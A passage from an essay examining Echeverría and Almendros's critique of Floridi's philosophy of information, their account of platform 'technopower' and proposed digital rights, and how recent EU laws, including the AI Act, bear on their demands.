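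Whether she is right depends on what people need the understanding for. Most adults can learn in an afternoon that a chatbot composes text from patterns it picked up in training, and that it can state falsehoods as fluently as truths. Knowing this is enough to make a student check a reference before copying it into an essay, but not to explain why the chatbot gave a particular answer, which often even its developers can't fully do. Her optimism is reasonable if the aim is to know when to check what a chatbot says, which is the kind of understanding most people need.

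It is hard to reconcile with the interface argument, though. If technological autonomy isn't viable today, a little good journalism won't restore it. The two positions are compatible if understanding gives people something less than autonomy, such as knowing when to distrust a machine or refuse to use it.

Generative AI has perhaps the easiest interface yet. The user types a request in ordinary language and has no menus to learn, so by her reasoning the need to understand should fall further. But the same user can ask the chatbot how a spreadsheet formula works and get a patient explanation, which no earlier interface offered. A café owner who can't program can have an AI agent write a small staff rota program designed the way he wants. He then depends less on the designs of the company that used to sell him rota software, and more on the company that runs the agent.

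Almendros herself doesn't go into any of this. She mentions generative AI in one sentence of her article and remarks in another that the human and the algorithmic are increasingly hard to tell apart. She has published very little on AI under her own name. Her Vernon Press author profile doesn't list it among her subjects, and Marcial Pons's table of contents for the second edition of the joint book includes robots but no heading on AI.

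Her two known talks, both with Echeverría, were presentations of their joint book. The first was the online launch in June 2020, in whose notice the Red Española de Filosofía warned of a new form of domination that affects the young above all, at ever earlier ages. The second was on 10 April 2024 at a public library in Salamanca, and was advertised in Biblioteca Pública Casa de las Conchas' poster *Tecnopersonas* (2024). Neither announcement mentions AI, and any interview she has given on the subject is hard to find. Echeverría has since taken up the topic without her. The congress programme *Cogito ergo... IA non sum* (2026), on the Red Española de Filosofía's website, lists him as the sole speaker of a lecture on technopowers and "non-human intelligences" in Ciudad Real in May 2026.

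## Whether values should decide how technology is built

If people depend on technologies that others design, the designers' values matter to everyone who uses them. Echeverría and Almendros discuss this issue in arguing against Luciano Floridi. They borrow much of their vocabulary from his philosophy of information, but they think his philosophy has no place for values or interests and so leaves out politics.

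### Infosphere, inforg and onlife

In *A look into the future impact of ICT on our lives* (2007), Floridi explained that the infosphere is larger than cyberspace because it includes analogue information, such as the cards in a library catalogue. He expected people to interpret more and more of the world in informational terms, until "infosphere" and "Being" meant the same thing.

An inforg is a connected informational organism. People become inforgs because their surroundings change, for instance when a new fridge copies its owner's preferences from the old one. A cyborg, by contrast, has machinery in its body.

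"Onlife" describes a life in which the line between online and offline has disappeared. Floridi (2012) wrote in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* that we no longer log in or out. He also chaired a group of scholars for the European Commission. The group presented its manifesto on onlife in Brussels in February 2013 (Floridi, 2015, *The Onlife Manifesto*). In her 2025 article, Almendros calls the youngest people the first natives of onlife.

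### The objections

Echeverría and Almendros accept these terms as descriptions of how people now live, but not as an account of what people are. They object that information explains little if everything is information, but this doesn't follow. Salt and spoons both consist of atoms, and chemistry still explains why salt dissolves in soup and a spoon doesn't.

Floridi's own answer relies on "levels of abstraction", meaning the sets of features that people choose to observe. In *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, he imagines three people discussing an unnamed object. A collector says it had one previous owner, a tinkerer says it has a replacement engine, and an economist mentions the price of its spare parts. All three can be right. Similarly, calling a woman a cluster of data is one of several descriptions of her, as is calling her 70 per cent water.

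The objection is stronger when we are trying to explain power. Facebook and a pensioner with a Facebook account are both informational entities, so that description can't explain why Facebook can shut the pensioner out.

Echeverría and Almendros also object that the world can work through information without being made of it. This is easy to accept for a hospital, which can't function without its patients' records but doesn't consist of them. The objection does apply to Floridi, who sometimes goes beyond levels of abstraction and makes claims about what things are. In 2007 he wrote that digital technologies had revealed the "intrinsically informational nature of human agents". In *Against digital ontology*, Floridi (2009) rejects the idea that the universe is a giant computer, but he keeps an "informational ontology" according to which the ultimate nature of reality is structural.

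Whether people are inforgs by nature matters politically because, if they are, nobody made them so. Echeverría and Almendros call the inforg a construct, not a discovery. They think power relations oblige people to live as inforgs, and that how deeply people can take part depends on money, since they need devices. Floridi also recognized this inequality, warning in 2007 of "digital favelas" for people shut out of the infosphere.

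Their remaining objection is that Floridi's ethics centres on agents. They think he looks for the source of conflicts in what agents (people, companies or programs) do, and overlooks the constraints that determine who can act at all. If a driver in Seville loses his account with a ride-hailing app after a few bad ratings, we could ask whether the passengers rated him unfairly, or whether the program that closed the account was too strict. Echeverría and Almendros would ask why he can't find passengers without the app, and why the company alone decides whether he may return.

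Floridi describes his ethics as "patient-oriented", meaning that it starts with whoever or whatever receives an action. He holds that everything that exists, even a stone, has some minimal claim to respect, and that evil consists in destroying or impoverishing things. On this view, we would begin with the driver's loss. This corrects Echeverría and Almendros's description of Floridi but doesn't fully answer them, because knowing what the driver lost doesn't tell us how the company came to have so much power over him.

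### Does Floridi think technology is neutral?

Floridi comes closer to an answer with "infraethics", his name for the arrangements that make moral action easier or harder. His examples include trust, privacy, transparency and fair competition. He introduced the idea in a 2012 article to explain how many small actions can add up to a large good or evil. There he called these arrangements "morally neutral per se" and compared them to pipes, which can improve the flow of water but not its quality. He pointed out that a society of Nazi fanatics might have a great deal of trust and openness among its members.

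That phrase partly supports the charge that he treats the informational environment as neutral. But in the same article he says that infraethics and moral values are never separate in reality. Floridi (2017), in *Infraethics*, later says it would be wrong to consider an infraethics neutral, and that design always embeds some values. A blunt airline butter knife and a bayonet can in theory serve the same purposes, but their designs make some uses much easier than others.

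Floridi went further in *On Good and Evil* (2023), an OEB Insights essay for a conference on education and technology. He thinks people who call technology neutral confuse a balance of forces with an absence of them. A ball may lie still because nothing is pushing it, or because two equal forces are pushing it from opposite sides. In his view, technologies can do good and harm, but values are always pushing on them, and a designer can make one side stronger. He calls the design of any technology "a moral act".

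The charge fails if it means that Floridi believes technology is neutral. He had denied this in print three years before Echeverría and Almendros published their article, which discusses works of his from 2007 to 2015. But their wording allows a more careful charge. They say that when a philosopher makes information the basic stuff of reality, readers easily take it for a neutral foundation and stop asking who built the system and who profits from it.

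The evidence on this is mixed. Floridi (2015), in *The New Grey Power*, certainly writes about who profits. He argues that power has passed from those who supply answers, such as newspapers, to those who control which questions people can ask. He mentions Google's near monopoly on how Europeans find information, and Facebook's experiment on 689,000 users, whose mix of positive and negative messages it altered without their knowledge. He wants legal and political institutions to keep this power in check. (He also discloses that he sat on Google's advisory council on the right to be forgotten.)

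In *Hyperhistory, the Emergence of the MASs, and the Design of Infraethics*, Floridi compares the decline of the nation state to apoptosis, the programmed death of cells that keeps a body healthy. He adds that information technologies "democratize" data and the power to process it by spreading both among many new agents. Echeverría and Almendros attribute the same decline to neoliberalism. In their account, governments left financial and informational markets unregulated, companies turned social life into a commodity, and a few of these companies gained the power that states had lost. The cell metaphor makes a political outcome look natural, even though Floridi also names the treaties and institutions that helped bring it about.

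Echeverría and Almendros still disagree with Floridi about whether harm from digital technologies is the exception. In 2023 Floridi compared these technologies, when properly designed, to a Swiss Army knife, and he asked readers to see harmful cases as exceptions to correct. Echeverría and Almendros think the harm comes from how the companies earn their money. Floridi is more convincing about satellite navigation, but they are more convincing about a social network that sells advertising, because it collects its users' data deliberately.

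Echeverría and Almendros conclude that information is never neutral, and that it has value, people value it, and it creates and destroys value. They are right about systems that collect records of what people look up, and about the companies that own those systems. A record of who looked up the last bus to an addiction clinic, for example, is worth money to some people and could lead to others losing their jobs. "Never" is hard to defend for single facts, since a bus timetable favours nobody in particular.

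### A new feudalism and a reworded declaration

In their joint book, Echeverría and Almendros base an argument about government on the claim that information is not neutral. Di Gregori reports that the book counts electricity, television, electronic money and video game companies among the lords of the air, along with the big internet companies. The book returns to Echeverría's comparison with feudal lords and describes a new feudalism with no separation of powers. Technopower is plainest when a platform makes the rules, judges its users and punishes them, jobs that a democratic state divides between a parliament, courts and police.

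The book's example of what can happen under such rule is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Most of the data came through a personality quiz. Only about 270,000 of those users had taken it, but Facebook then let apps collect data on users' friends too. Facebook's rules forbade passing the data to such a firm, but it was up to Facebook to notice the breach and enforce them. Echeverría and Almendros connect the case with Facebook's praise of transparency, which encouraged people to hand over details of their private lives. It is doubtful that the firm's profiles changed many votes, but the example doesn't depend on that, because millions of people lost control of their data through a quiz they had never seen.

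Echeverría and Almendros want laws to govern the networks, replacing the terms of use that each company imposes by private contract. They base their proposal on the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, reworded to apply to networks as well as territories. The original forbids distinctions based on race, sex, religion and so on, and they add distinctions based on where someone connects from and on people's cognitive and technological abilities. For example, someone who can't manage an online form would keep the right to whatever the form was for.

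The declaration isn't a binding treaty, so new wording alone would not get the Seville driver his account back. Di Gregori lists two proposals that would give it more force: an independent "techno-judicial" power to regulate the third environment, and public clouds under public management. The book also proposes that users should own their data. Ownership might achieve less than it seems to, because owners can sell. If a company may demand the data as a condition of having an account, most people will probably click "Accept" as before. A right that users cannot sign away would protect them better.

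### Resistance against the clouds

These proposals need a legislature and courts, but Echeverría and Almendros show little faith in the state in the article they published the same year. They argue that states govern by predicting the effects of their decisions, while innovation produces effects that nobody can predict. They also cite the United Nations summits on the information society in 2003 and 2005, which they consider failures.

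Echeverría and Almendros think online activism repeats this mistake when it addresses its demands to governments that no longer hold the power. It also organises on platforms that profit from it. A campaign against Facebook on Facebook brings the company visitors and data, and if the campaign catches on, complaining becomes a fashion that the platform can sell. They argue that platforms tolerate such protest but shut out or censor criticism that could really damage them. They conclude that only an attack on the platforms themselves can change anything.

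The Cambridge Analytica case, which they call the tip of the iceberg, is a fair test of this. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over its handling of users' privacy, so a state could still hurt the company. But Facebook took in about $70 billion that year and went on selling advertising based on personal data. The state had less power over Facebook than the scandal seemed to require.

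Echeverría and Almendros's alternative is resistance "against the clouds", which they say has to be hacker resistance. People must understand their dependence on the informational system, the conditions that maintain it and the logic by which it works, and then be able to attack that logic. Most of this is research. They want studies of how information acquires economic value, how marketing influences behaviour, and which company uses which technique and for what purpose. Only attacking the system's logic requires advanced technical skill.

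The resistance also needs values of its own, which they set against those of the platforms:

| What the platforms promote | What resistance should promote |
| --- | --- |
| Transparency | Anonymity |
| Open sharing | Encrypted sharing |
| Use and consumption | Creation |
| Dependent connection | Independent, chosen connection |
| Strategy and passivity | Surprise and attack |

A neighbourhood group could satisfy the first four rows without harming anyone by writing its own encrypted messaging program and running it on a computer in somebody's garage. The last row is difficult because Echeverría and Almendros want groups whom nobody can identify and whose attacks nobody can foresee, but they don't say what the groups may attack. If one of them broke into the servers of a large messaging company, it would also gain access to the private messages of people who use the service because their relatives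 do. For Floridi, unauthorised access is a breach of privacy even if the hacker does nothing with what he finds.

Anonymity also means that nobody can vote a group out or take it to court, which is the same objection Echeverría and Almendros make to the lords of the air. They write that technopolitics can't be parliamentary but should be able to be democratic. They don't explain how anonymous groups would be held accountable.

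### Solutionism and literacy

Five years later, Almendros criticises solutionism without calling for attacks. Solutionism is the critic Evgeny Morozov's word for the belief that technology can solve any problem. She argues that it leads people to turn every problem into a technological one, particularly in education and politics. For example, a school whose pupils read badly might buy a reading app but still teach them in a class of 32 and keep the library locked. She thinks this optimism has hidden society's responsibilities towards the young.

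Almendros wants critical technological literacy instead, both in classrooms and, urgently, among adults. A girl who edits videos well has a skill, but to be critically literate, on a reasonable reading of the term, she would also need to ask who earns money from her videos and why the app shows people one of them rather than another. Almendros connects this with democracy, saying that online petitions, politics by tweet and technology magnates in government posts no longer seem strange to young people, for whom democratic values mean less than they did to earlier generations.

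Almendros says very little in her solo work about choosing values at the design stage. She observes that people constantly use technologies whose design they don't know, but she doesn't say which values designers should start from or who should choose them. She writes about maintaining rights and freedoms but proposes no laws. The legal proposals are in the joint book, and the closest thing to a programme for design is the joint article's call for technical knowledge filled with "subversive values".

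Floridi says more about design in a 2023 essay for OEB Insights, where he asks which values, and whose, should have priority when someone builds a technology. He mentions microwave ovens that stop when the door opens and guns that only a verified user can fire. He thinks values already decide how people build technology, and that defenders of neutrality hide the choice of values. Almendros could accept this, and it would strengthen her case, because a safe default protects even people who have had no lessons in technology.

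Almendros and *The Onlife Manifesto* also agree on literacy, since the manifesto has its own section on "Becoming a Digitally Literate Society". It is harder to say whether literacy can offset dependence on a few companies. If a school in Lugo kept all its homework, marks and messages on one American company's cloud, every parent could take an evening course and learn what the company collects. Their children would still need to log in the next morning, and no family could switch to another service alone. This is what we would expect if Almendros is right that technological autonomy isn't viable today.

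The course could still lead to change if the parents acted together. They might persuade the regional government to demand a contract that bans advertising profiles and lets the school take its files elsewhere. Literacy would then have given voters and officials the knowledge to use public power. It can't replace that power, and a government that offers courses instead of rules leaves the problem to the people with the least influence over the design.

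Public clouds would reduce the dependence more directly, but officials who hold every family's messages may be tempted to read them, so the independent judicial power the book proposes would be essential. A public social network would also be of little use if everyone's friends stayed on the private one.

### What the law has changed

European law has moved some way towards the book's demands since 2020. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they close an account, and larger ones must let users complain and take the dispute to an outside body. This would help the Seville driver less than it would help a social network user, because his dispute is mainly about work. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to connect with rivals that ask, which makes it easier for users to leave without losing touch with friends. The Data Act lets people who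 wear smartwatches obtain the data their watches generate and have it sent to another company. Spain also adopted a Charter of Digital Rights in 2021, but, like the reworded declaration, it is not binding.

These laws weaken the claim that states can't regulate what they can't predict. The Digital Services Act, for instance, makes the largest platforms assess the risks of their own services every year, so legislators don't have to foresee each new product. Companies still write their own terms of use, though, and the law only sets limits on those terms.

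The European Union's AI Act reaches further into design. The Next Web reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, and restrict their access to the market (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). It can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks that arise during development. Engineers must therefore answer to a public authority for some choices they make before anyone uses the model, but the company still decides what to build and how to make money from it.
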